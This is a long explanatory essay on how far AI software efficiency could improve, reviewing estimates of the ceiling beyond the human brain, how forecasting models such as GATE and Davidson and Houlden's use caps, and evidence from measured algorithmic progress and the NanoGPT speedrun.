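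Better learning rules are estimated to improve efficiency by a factor of 3 to 30. One reason to expect a gain is that evolution often keeps a poor design because it can't start again. For example, a nerve in the giraffe runs all the way down the neck and back up to end close to where it began. Engineers could also write a learning algorithm much longer than the billion or so bits that fit in the genome. Davidson and Houlden mention that AI might write knowledge into a program instead of learning it, but then the efficiency gain has no useful limit, because a program that contains a finished model only has to copy it. Even without stored knowledge, the range looks arbitrary. In Korchinski, Favero and Wyart's artificial language, predicting hidden symbols instead of tokens reduced the number of examples needed by a factor of about 500, well above 30.

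Coordination contributes a factor of 3 to 10 to the estimate, because people have to put their thoughts into words while copies of an AI could exchange their internal states directly. This would make a team more capable without making any member learn more efficiently. One commenter on Forethought's paper objected more generally to treating so many different things as a single quantity called software. Developers could at least measure the gain from coordination by comparing teams of models that exchange text with teams that exchange internal states.

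### Adding up the ranges

Multiplying the seven lowest figures gives about 7,300, or 4 OOMs, and multiplying the seven highest gives 9 × 10¹³, or 14 OOMs. Davidson and Houlden thought the upper figure was extremely high and suspected that it counted some gains more than once. For instance, freedom from physical constraints partly means having better learning rules. They therefore lowered the upper figure to 10 OOMs, which makes their final range for improvement beyond the brain 4 to 10 OOMs.

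A total of 4 or 14 OOMs is unlikely if the items are independent, because all seven would have to be at the same end of their ranges. If every value in each range (counted in OOMs) were also equally likely, the total would fall between about 7 and 11 OOMs 90% of the time. But the same few people supplied many of the guesses, and if they are too optimistic about one item, they are probably too optimistic about others.

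Davidson and Houlden then add to this range the gap between the brain and a future AI that can fully automate AI research. They assume that developers will train this AI with 10²⁸ FLOP and that it will do as much work per FLOP as a human expert. A human lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual estimate, so the gap is 4 OOMs, which they widen to between 2 and 6. The total is 6 to 16 OOMs of possible improvement, with a midpoint of 11.

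An earlier Forethought note, from March 2025, gives a midpoint of about 12 OOMs. It uses the same 4 to 10 OOMs beyond the brain but starts from GPT-6, which Forethought expected OpenAI to train with 10²⁹ FLOP. That put GPT-6 five OOMs behind the brain and made the total 9 to 15. The *New York Times* has since reported a figure of almost 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-6 Astra, which would make the gap 3 OOMs and the total 7 to 13, with a midpoint of 10. The estimated distance to the limit thus falls by 2 OOMs because a training run was smaller than expected, without any new evidence about the limit.

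### What Finnveden corrected

Forethought's paper first gave the highest total as 12 orders of magnitude. In the comments, Lukas Finnveden added up the items and got 14. Davidson corrected the sum but kept the final upper figure at 10.

Finnveden also doubted that 14 OOMs was extremely high for a limit on what any technology could do. As a comparison, he said that the cost of transistors had fallen by about eight OOMs between 1969 and 2005, though he admitted that the example was somewhat cherry-picked. Davidson replied that transistors had started out much worse than what evolution had produced. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and 20 watts, a brain does about 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule, which is still slightly better than current chips. Landauer's limit is about 6 OOMs above the brain's efficiency. Because transistors started so far behind, the fall in their cost doesn't show how far a technology can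 go beyond biology.

The paper notes that the gains it estimates would be much larger than any on record. Epoch AI found that the compute needed to match GPT-2 fell by two orders of magnitude in three years, and it found no examples of much bigger gains. Finnveden also pointed out that this is a downward gain, meaning the same ability for less compute, while the estimate concerns upward gains, which have more room. Davidson agreed that this weakened the case against a high upper figure.

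The calculation about the brain's data also gives a downward gain, because it keeps the loss fixed, but the difference between downward and upward gains hardly matters here. By the same formula, a model with the brain's 100,000 parameters per data point would need about 130,000 times as much compute to match a well-proportioned model trained with 6 × 10²³ FLOP. That is an upward gain of 5.1 OOMs, compared with a downward gain of 4.7.

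### Evidence about the limit itself

Another commenter made a more basic criticism of Forethought's paper. The paper says that better data could bring a 300-fold gain, but gives no reason why the gain couldn't be 3,000-fold or three-million-fold, and known physical limits hardly restrict the answer. The commenter found no evidence about the limits, "not even informal argument", and worried that readers would mistake the paper's mathematics for evidence.

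Davidson said he had interviewed people about how learning might improve beyond the brain, asked them to guess the size of each gain, and had others review the results. He called the range for better learning rules "especially ungrounded" and agreed that the true uncertainty was wider than his figures suggested. He then added warnings about guesswork to the paper. But he maintained that the paper still contained some evidence, because readers could trace several of the numbers to their sources and because ten orders of magnitude is a lot compared with past gains in machine learning.

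The criticism is right about the upper figure. Past gains show only how far researchers have come, and a list of possible improvements can't rule out others that nobody has thought of. The lower figure is also uncertain. It assumes that every item is worth at least a factor of three and that better data for the brain's size is worth at least ten. If three of the smaller items were worth nothing, the minimum would drop from 4 OOMs to about 2.4.

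Davidson thought that a week of research and expert interviews could substantially improve the estimate. He also described a way to measure the size of upward gains, but knew of no data on it. Researchers could train the best possible model today with the compute used for GPT-2 or GPT-3, then use the old scaling curves to calculate how much compute the methods of that time would have needed to match it. A gain of many OOMs would make the upper end of the estimate more plausible, but it would not show where the gains must stop.

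## What difference does a cap make in AI forecasts?

Forecasters who model AI progress usually cap how far efficiency can rise. Their caps range from a factor of 50 to 16 orders of magnitude, but the choice of cap hardly affects forecasts of the next few orders of magnitude of progress, because in most of these models research becomes harder long before software gets near the cap. The choice matters much more when a forecast depends on many orders of magnitude of efficiency gains, or when AI systems speed up their own improvement.

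### How forecasters choose a cap

In a 2020 report, Cotra assumed that the compute needed to train transformative AI would halve every few years until it had fallen by a maximum amount. Each of the report's six biological anchors has its own cap on this reduction. The last column below shows when each requirement would reach its cap if it fell at a steady rate from 2020.

| Anchor | Halving time | Maximum reduction | Year it reaches the cap |
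|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 3.5 years | 2 OOMs | 2043 |
| Neural network, quick feedback | 3 years | 2 OOMs | 2040 |
| Neural network, slower feedback | 2 years | 3 OOMs | 2040 |
| Neural network, very slow feedback | 2 years | 4 OOMs | 2047 |
| Genome | 3 years | 3 OOMs | 2050 |
| Evolution | 2 years | 5 OOMs | 2053 |

These limits are judgments, and they generally allow larger reductions where the starting requirement is larger. At Cotra's rates, they make little difference before 2040 but a large one by 2100. A requirement that halved every two years would fall by 12 orders of magnitude in 80 years without a cap, compared with three to five with one.

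Faster progress would reach the same caps much sooner. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes Cotra's main evidence, Hernandez and Brown's finding that the compute needed for a fixed result in image recognition halved about every 16 months. A more recent estimate is that efficiency in language and image models improves by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. At that rate, efficiency gains would have reached a cap of two orders of magnitude by 2025.

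Davidson's 2023 model for Open Philanthropy forecasts how quickly AI would go from automating some work to automating all of it. Davidson used the brain to set the model's cap on efficiency gains. His median estimate for training artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do almost any mental task, was 10³⁶ FLOP without further software progress. A human lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ FLOP, which leaves room for 12 orders of magnitude of improvement from better software.

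Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the economy, has a much lower cap. Its table of settings lists it as 10,000 times the software efficiency of 2025, but the accompanying explanation gives 100,000 times. Users can choose any value from 50 times to 100 million times. Epoch AI calls the number highly speculative and gives three rough arguments for it.

The first argument is an estimate of the least compute that could train a good image classifier. Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved that a smooth function needs at least n × d parameters to fit n data points that vary in d independent ways. Epoch AI sets n to 1,000, the number of classes in a standard collection of photographs called ImageNet, and d to 40, which gives 40,000 parameters. Training them on 400,000 pieces of images takes about 10¹¹ FLOP, while a leading classifier took 4 × 10²¹, more than ten orders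 of magnitude more.

This calculation uses the number of classes where the theorem uses the number of examples. ImageNet has about 1.3 million training images, and using that number in both places raises the minimum to about 1.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and shrinks the gap to 4.4 orders of magnitude. Even this isn't a firm limit, because the theorem applies to models that fit the noise in their training labels, which a good classifier doesn't have to do.

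Epoch AI's second argument is Davidson's comparison with the brain, which gives 12 orders of magnitude (OOMs). The third is that efficiency has already improved by about four OOMs since 2014, and that another four seem more likely than not. GATE's default cap is close to this last figure. Users can raise the cap to at most eight OOMs, so they can't test the higher estimates from the other two arguments.

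The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) sets a limit on AI's ability. It forecasts when AI will automate coding, then the choice of research directions, and finally how quickly AI will improve itself. In the last stage, progress levels off at "the limits of intelligence". The AI Futures Project says these limits slow the approach to superintelligence somewhat, but usually not by much. It defines superintelligence as AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, so the limits matter little if they are well beyond that level.

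The dates in these forecasts have depended more on the assumed rate of progress than on the cap. According to the AI Futures Project, Davidson's model originally predicted AGI in 2040. With newer data, it gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s, because compute and algorithms both improved faster than Davidson expected.

### A cap that slows growth from the start

Software in GATE doesn't improve at full speed until it hits the cap. The model multiplies its growth rate by

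(log S_max − log S)/(log S_max − log S₀)

where S is the current efficiency, S₀ the starting efficiency and S_max the cap. The fraction starts at one and falls to zero. With a cap of four OOMs, software that has gained two OOMs grows half as fast as it would without a cap.

Suppose efficiency would rise by 0.4 OOMs a year without a cap. After ten years it would have gained four OOMs, compared with 3.1 under a cap of eight OOMs, 2.5 under a cap of four, and 1.5 under a cap of 1.7 (a factor of 50). Raising the cap from four to eight OOMs adds only 0.6 OOMs in the first decade.

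In GATE, each improvement is also harder to find than the last, and this slows growth more than the cap does for most of the way to the cap. For a fixed research budget, growth is proportional to S^(−0.32), so a gain of two OOMs makes it 4.4 times slower. At that point, the cap makes it only twice as slow. The cap has the larger effect only in about the last quarter of an OOM before it is reached.

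### Returns that fall to zero

Davidson and Houlden's 2025 model at Forethought starts when AI can do all the research at an AI company. Better software then provides more research labour, which improves the software further, while compute stays fixed. The result depends mainly on the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software doubles when total research effort doubles. Each doubling of software takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1.

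The returns fall by the same amount at every doubling and reach zero at the ceiling. The model repeats two calculations:

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

next r = r − r₀/N

Here r₀ is the starting value of r, N is the number of doublings between the start and the ceiling, and p accounts for the efficiency lost when many researchers work in parallel. The median values are 1.2 for r₀ and 0.3 for p. Software had previously doubled every three months, and full automation makes progress eight times faster, so the first doubling takes about 11.4 days.

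Finding N requires converting the ceiling from OOMs into doublings of software. The range of 6 to 16 OOMs for the ceiling has a midpoint of 11, and Davidson and Houlden treat each OOM as one year of AI progress at recent rates. They count a year as four doublings of effective compute, slightly more than the 3.3 in an OOM, which puts the ceiling 44 doublings of effective compute away. A doubling of software in this model, however, is any improvement as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI. They count each doubling of training efficiency as two doublings of software because it also makes the AI more capable.

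A year of progress should therefore equal eight doublings of software, which puts the ceiling 88 doublings away. This agrees with their other assumptions, that software doubles four times a year and accounts for half of all progress. It also fits their results, because some of their simulations reach ten years of progress. That takes 80 doublings, which would be impossible if the most distant ceiling were only 64 doublings away.

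The first step multiplies the doubling time by 2^(−0.05), or 0.966, so the second doubling takes 11.0 days. The returns fall by 1.2/88 to 1.186, and the third doubling takes 10.7 days. The table shows the later steps.

| Doublings completed | Returns (r) | Time for the next doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 11.4 days |
| 15 | 0.995 | 8.6 days |
| 22 | 0.90 | 9.2 days |
| 44 | 0.60 | 43 days |
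| 66 | 0.30 | 40 years |

The returns fall below 1 after one sixth of the doublings, whether the ceiling is 44 or 88 doublings away, because 1.2 × (1 − 1/6) = 1. Progress peaks at that point, after less than five months, when it is only about a third faster than at the start. It then slows, although five sixths of the possible doublings remain. Three quarters of the way to the ceiling, it has practically stopped, and restarting it would take more compute.

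In a model with no ceiling, if r stayed at 1.2, each doubling would take 3.4% less time than the previous one. The doubling times would add up to a finite total, so software would become infinitely good after 11 months. The cap prevents this absurd result but has little effect on the first few years' worth of progress. The next table uses the same median values and changes only the ceiling.

| Distance to the ceiling | Time to make three years' progress | Progress in the first year |
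|---|---|---|
| 6 OOMs | 9.3 months | 3.4 years |
| 11 OOMs | 7.3 months | 4.4 years |
| 16 OOMs | 6.9 months | 5.2 years |
| No ceiling | 6.2 months | Unlimited |

### Moving the ceiling

Davidson and Houlden ran their model many times with values drawn at random from their ranges. They found about a 60% chance that AI would make at least three years of progress in one year, and about a 20% chance that it would make at least ten.

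After Finnveden questioned the ceiling on gains beyond the human brain, Davidson raised it from 10 orders of magnitude to 16 and reran the simulation. The chance of three years' progress in one year barely changed, but the chance of ten years' progress in one year rose by about ten percentage points, from around 15%. The chance of 15 years' progress within four months rose from about zero to about 10%.

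Another experiment with the model shows why the chance of making ten years of progress in one year is so sensitive to the ceiling. With no ceiling, the chance is about 60%, roughly the chance that r starts above 1. It is also about 60% if the ceiling stays but r starts at 3.6, the highest value in its range, because the ceiling is more than ten years of progress away in about that share of the simulations. Progress this fast needs both a high r and a distant ceiling, which is much less likely than either alone. If r stayed constant until software reached the ceiling, the chance would be about 33%. The gradual fall in r lowers it to about 20%, but lowers the chance of three years of progress in one year by only 5 to 10 percentage points.

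Davidson's test may understate the effect of the ceiling, because the starting value of r also depends on it. Davidson and Houlden began with an estimate of 1.4 from image recognition and raised it to 1.7 through several adjustments. They then assumed that software was about 10 OOMs from its limit, so that r would fall by 0.17 per OOM, and that software would improve by three OOMs before AI automated research. This lowered r to 1.2. If the limit were 20 OOMs away, the same reasoning would lower r by only half as much, to a starting value of about 1.45. Progress would then speed up for 31% of a longer path.

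One of their variants begins before AI has fully automated research, changes the median r to 1.7 and moves the ceiling three orders of magnitude further away. The chance of three years' progress in one year rises only from 56% in the main version to 59%, but the chance of ten years' progress in one year rises from 17% to 32%. In the variant, AI's help with research also increases gradually, so the more distant ceiling doesn't explain the whole difference.

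There is no evidence that returns fall in equal steps. Davidson and Houlden point out that returns could stay near their starting value until software is within an OOM of the limit. They could also drop much earlier, for instance if later improvements required huge experiments that nobody had the compute to run. In the discussion of the paper, Davidson considered the possibility of an early drop a reason to think the model too aggressive. Even if r started at 4 and the limit were 15 OOMs away, he thought r could well fall below 1 within a few OOMs. The distance to the ceiling would then have little effect on where progress slowed.

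### Forecasts without a cap

Thomas Kwa's model, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), sets no limit on software efficiency, but diminishing returns slow progress. The growth rate of efficiency S is research output multiplied by S^(−β), where β is between 0.3 and 1. Once software is 1,000 times as efficient, the same research output produces a growth rate 8 to 1,000 times lower. But research output keeps rising because AI takes over more of the work and companies buy more compute.

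In the median simulation, AI research is 99% automated in 2032. Strong diminishing returns delay this only slightly. With β at 0.9, near the top of its range, the median date is 2034. By 2035, software in most simulations is between 1,000 and ten million times as efficient as at the start of 2026.

Many of these simulations would exceed GATE's default cap. In Kwa's model, the share of research tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. With values in the middle of Kwa's ranges, going from 37.5% of tasks to 99% takes about 6.3 OOMs of effective compute. Growth in physical compute adds about 2.3 OOMs by mid-2032, so software has to add the other four. Software growth stops at GATE's default cap, which is also four OOMs away. Adding such a cap to Kwa's model would delay the 99% milestone by years, while a cap of 12 OOMs would delay it only slightly.

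Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett were more sceptical. Forethought reports that in 2025 they doubted the feedback loop from AI improving its own software would last for more than one OOM of algorithmic progress. In Davidson and Houlden's model, low returns can keep the loop that short even if the ceiling is far away. If r starts at 0.4, the bottom of their range, the first OOM takes about a year even with the ceiling 11 OOMs away, and each later doubling takes at least 40% longer than the one before. If Erdil and Barnett are right, it makes no difference to the feedback loop whether the ceiling is six or 16 OOMs away.

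### When the cap decides the forecast

A forecaster can ignore a distant cap if the forecast needs only a small part of the possible gain. In Davidson and Houlden's model, three years of progress covers 27% of the distance to the median ceiling, and raising the ceiling from 11 to 16 orders of magnitude brings the date forward by less than two weeks. The AI Futures Project's limits matter little for the same reason, provided that its definition of superintelligence sets a level well below them.

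The cap matters most when software has to close a large gap between the compute that training needs and the compute available. Suppose an ability would take 10³⁶ FLOP to train with today's methods, the figure Davidson used for AGI. GATE assumes that a dollar of hardware performs about 10¹⁸ FLOP a year. With a software cap of four OOMs, training would still take 10³² FLOP, or $100 trillion of today's hardware running for a year, which is nearly the world's annual economic output. A cap of eight OOMs would reduce the cost to $10 billion, and a cap of 12 OOMs to $1 million. Better chips would lower all three figures, but whether anyone could afford the first depends on how much they improve.

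The cap also determines how far AI could eventually improve itself if returns stay above 1. Each doubling then comes faster than the last, and with enough experiments and data, only the cap stops the process in the equations. So a forecast of the final level of ability is mostly a guess about the cap, even if the rest of the model is based on good measurements.

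## Is measured progress levelling off?

Past efficiency gains show no sign of an approaching ceiling, but the measurements are so rough that one could be fairly close without anyone noticing. Estimates of the yearly gain differ by more than a factor of ten, and part of the measured gain may come from larger training runs and better text rather than better learning methods. In a public contest with a fixed target and fixed hardware, progress slowed for more than a year and then sped up sharply in 2026.

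### How fast efficiency improves

Anson Ho reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI in February 2026. His best guess is that the compute needed for a given ability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and 50-fold. Efficiency gains would reach a cap of four orders of magnitude in less than two and a half years at the fastest of these rates and in about 13 years at the slowest.

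Researchers make such estimates in two ways. One is to choose a level of ability and measure how fast the compute needed to reach it has fallen from model to model. Few models have both a reliable compute figure and comparable test scores, so a single unusual pair can distort the result. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the compute. If that rate held for a year, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million.

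The other way is to fit one statistical model to many systems at once, as Ho and colleagues did in 2024. They found a gain of about three times a year. Their model assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, which is false. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that this could make the estimate much too high or too low, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times lower. Ho calls the objection potentially devastating. With errors this large, these estimates might not show a halving of the yearly rate since 2020.

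### Gains that grow with scale

Ho and colleagues' estimate implies a total gain of about 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT, investigates which inventions produced it. In ablation experiments, they trained small transformers with modern features removed, such as the current optimizer or the current way of marking word order, and measured how much more compute each version needed to reach the same loss.

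Most of the tested changes improved training efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together, they made training 7.9 times as efficient as with an LSTM, although multiplying their separate gains would give 21.7. Published estimates for untested changes, including better training text and mixture-of-experts designs, bring the total to about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

Most of the missing gain seems to come from scale, because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with the training budget. According to Epoch AI, the trend in the paper's first version gives a total gain of more than 20,000 times when extended to 10²³ FLOP.

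The revised paper explains the pattern with two exponents. The loss above the floor scales as compute to the power −0.093 for transformers and −0.067 for LSTMs, so each tenfold increase in a transformer's budget multiplies its advantage over an LSTM by about 2.4. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which the paper takes as the typical budget of 2023, the estimated total gain is 3,360-fold. Replacing LSTMs with transformers contributes a factor of 352, the Chinchilla rule 3.7, and everything else 2.6. The first two changes account for 88% of the gain, measured in orders of magnitude.

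The LSTM experiments behind these totals stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% larger or smaller, the total could range from about 500 to 36,000. Few researchers have tried to tune large LSTMs, so better settings might also narrow the gap.

If the pattern is right, measured efficiency can rise without any new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if developers had invented nothing after the modern transformer and had only kept enlarging their training runs, efficiency relative to an LSTM would still have grown by about 63% a year. Relative to an older transformer, it wouldn't have grown at all. If a shortage of chips or electricity then stopped the runs from growing, measured progress would stop too, even though no ceiling had been reached.

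Scale can't explain all of the progress, however. Ho points out that models improved considerably in the year before his review, although training compute hardly grew. He thinks better data is the more likely cause.

### Better text

Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is progress in data. Developers used to train on barely filtered web pages, but they now use heavily processed text, much of it written by other models and aimed at the tasks they want a model to do well. They also spend billions of dollars a year on data, which suggests that it makes a substantial difference.

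Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this idea on small models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published training recipe and one public collection of text, then trained models on combinations of recipe and text with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Because the texts differed, they compared average scores on ten fairly easy tests instead of losses. Over that period, better text cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7.

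Multiplying the two gains gives 44, but the newest recipe and the newest text together were only about 15 times as efficient as the oldest pair, an improvement of 1.57 times a year. As in Gundlach and colleagues' ablations, combining the gains from separate inventions overstates the total.

Gains from choosing better text have a limit. Most of the collections are different selections from the same archive of web pages, and Patel and Han describe the improvement as using up a finite stock. Large models may also gain less from strict filtering, because it leaves so little text that they have to be trained on it many times. Model-generated text might extend the supply, but Patel and Han didn't test this.

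In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach is less convinced that the text itself improved so much. A copy of the smallest GPT-2 model matched the original on one test after training on a tenth as many tokens, but OpenAI had trained the original on the same text many times, whereas the copy saw each token about once. Gundlach suspects that better text reduced the number of tokens needed by a factor of only two to four, and that the rest of the reduction came from using text more sensibly.

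### Ceilings on one set-up

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, separates improvements in learning from what he calls optimizations, which make a particular program run faster on particular chips. He accepts that optimizations can make a carelessly written program much faster, perhaps by a factor of 20, but they always have a ceiling. If a training run uses 40% of its chips' top speed, for example, better programming can make it at most 2.5 times as fast on those chips at the same precision. New hardware brings new inefficiencies to remove, so optimization continues, but the gains don't accumulate year after year.

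Byrnes estimates that, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla rule, improvements to the learning method itself have raised efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. He checks this against nanochat, a small public model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. It cost $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving might consist of factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning methods, 2.5 from optimizations and 8 from better data. Only the better learning methods and better data reduce the FLOP needed, by a combined factor of about 1.7 a year.

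The split is a guess, and Byrnes says he has never trained a language model. He takes the history of language models as mild evidence that researchers quickly get close to the limit of a given approach, then need a different one for further large gains.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, shows how one set-up improves over time. Contestants compete to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed sample of web text in the shortest time, using eight Nvidia H100 chips. Each record comes with its code. METR (2026) counted 77 records from 36 contributors by March 2026. The later times below come from *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026).

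| Date | Best time | Speed-up since May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | 1 |
| January 2025 | 3.6 minutes | 13 |
| March 2026 | 86 seconds | 31 |
| October 2026, before Brunborg's run | 39.9 seconds | 68 |
| 28 October 2026 | 6.7 seconds | 400 |

Training speed doubled about every two months in the first eight months of the NanoGPT speedrun, but only about every 11 months over the next 14. Around the three-minute mark, three consecutive records cut the time by less than 2% in total. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 changes from a later, more productive period, each worth an estimated four seconds or less. A curve drawn through the records in March 2026 would have shown gains shrinking towards a limit.

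Then one entry cut the record time by 41%, to 39.9 seconds, with a long list of changes to the model, the optimizer and the arithmetic. No earlier record since January 2025 had cut it by more than about 8%. Brunborg's run cut the time by another 83%, more than all the earlier records since January 2025 combined.

Brunborg's method uses the computer's ordinary processors, which had mostly been idle, to scan 37 billion tokens of text and record which tokens follow each short sequence. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. On passages from *The Merchant of Venice* and other texts that appear only a few times in the 37 billion tokens, a model with hints has a loss of 0.03 to 0.19, compared with 3.4 to 4.6 without them. Most of the overall gain, however, comes from more ordinary phrases.

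How much of this counts as more efficient learning is debatable. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model of this size would train on about 2.5 billion tokens, so the method saves time partly by using far more text. It also stores much of what it takes from that text in a table outside the network. A model that reaches the target loss by looking up phrases may be worse at other tasks than one that reached it without the table. Still, contestants had spent two years on the problem before somebody found a sixfold improvement. The apparent limit applied to models that had to learn everything through gradient training, which the rules didn't require.

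The contest's models are also tiny compared with commercial ones. They have about 124 million parameters, and some of the tricks work only at that size. Others also work on larger models. Muon, an optimizer invented for the speedrun, has since been used to train large models such as Kimi K2, and Gundlach found similar gains when contestants' methods were applied to a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

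Gundlach estimates that efficiency at this scale improved by about 1.6 times a year between 2019 and 2026 with the training text held fixed, and perhaps 2.2 times a year when better use of data is included. He made these estimates before the October records. He expects the contest to reach a limit eventually, as speedrunning contests do, but thinks the compute and text needed could first fall by several more orders of magnitude.

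### What each gain costs

Record times alone don't show whether ideas are running out, because more people may be looking for them. Thomas Kwa, whose forecasting model assumes diminishing returns, looked at how much code the speedrun's improvements took. When the record was around three minutes, people were still finding improvements, but these were smaller than earlier ones and needed more code.

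METR (2026) later estimated the hours of work behind each record, using interviews with two leading contestants and an AI system's reading of the code. Making training 1% faster cost about $200 of labour before January 2025 and about $2,500, or 16 hours, afterwards. METR attributes the low early cost mostly to contestants copying techniques that other researchers had already developed. An original idea took about eight times as much work per 1% speedup as a copied one.

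Between three minutes and one and a half, however, the effort needed for a 1% gain stayed about the same. This doesn't rule out Kwa's assumption that each gain is harder to find than the last. In his model, doubling efficiency makes the next 1% take only 1.2 to 2 times as much effort, and METR's figures are too rough to exclude the lower part of that range. For example, one contestant remembered spending 40 hours on a change for which the AI system's estimate was seven. METR doubts that the effort would stay constant over a wider range.

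### Why an S-curve looks exponential

Growth towards a ceiling often follows an S-curve, which rises steeply at first and then flattens. Suppose that efficiency starts at 1 and at first triples every year. If the ceiling is K, a standard S-curve gives an efficiency after t years of

K·3^t/(K − 1 + 3^t)

The table compares two ceilings with growth that never slows.

| Years | No ceiling | Ceiling of one million | Ceiling of one billion |
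|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| 8 | 6,561 | 6,518 | 6,561 |
| 12 | 531,000 | 347,000 | 531,000 |
| 16 | 43 million | 977,000 | 41 million |

After eight years, efficiency has risen by almost four orders of magnitude. It is less than 1% lower than it would be without the ceiling of one million, a difference too small for any existing measurement to detect. The shortfall reaches a factor of two only when efficiency is at half its ceiling, and by then one doubling is left. Eight years of perfect data also could not distinguish a ceiling of one billion from one of a trillion.

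Growth might instead slow gradually from the start, as it does in GATE. If the yearly gain, measured in orders of magnitude, shrinks in proportion to the number left before the ceiling, a ceiling of one million would lower it from threefold to about 1.8-fold after eight years, and a ceiling of one trillion would lower it to about 2.2-fold. This slowdown would give more warning, but all three rates lie within the 95% interval of 1.5 to 64 times a year that Epoch AI gives for Ho and colleagues' estimate.
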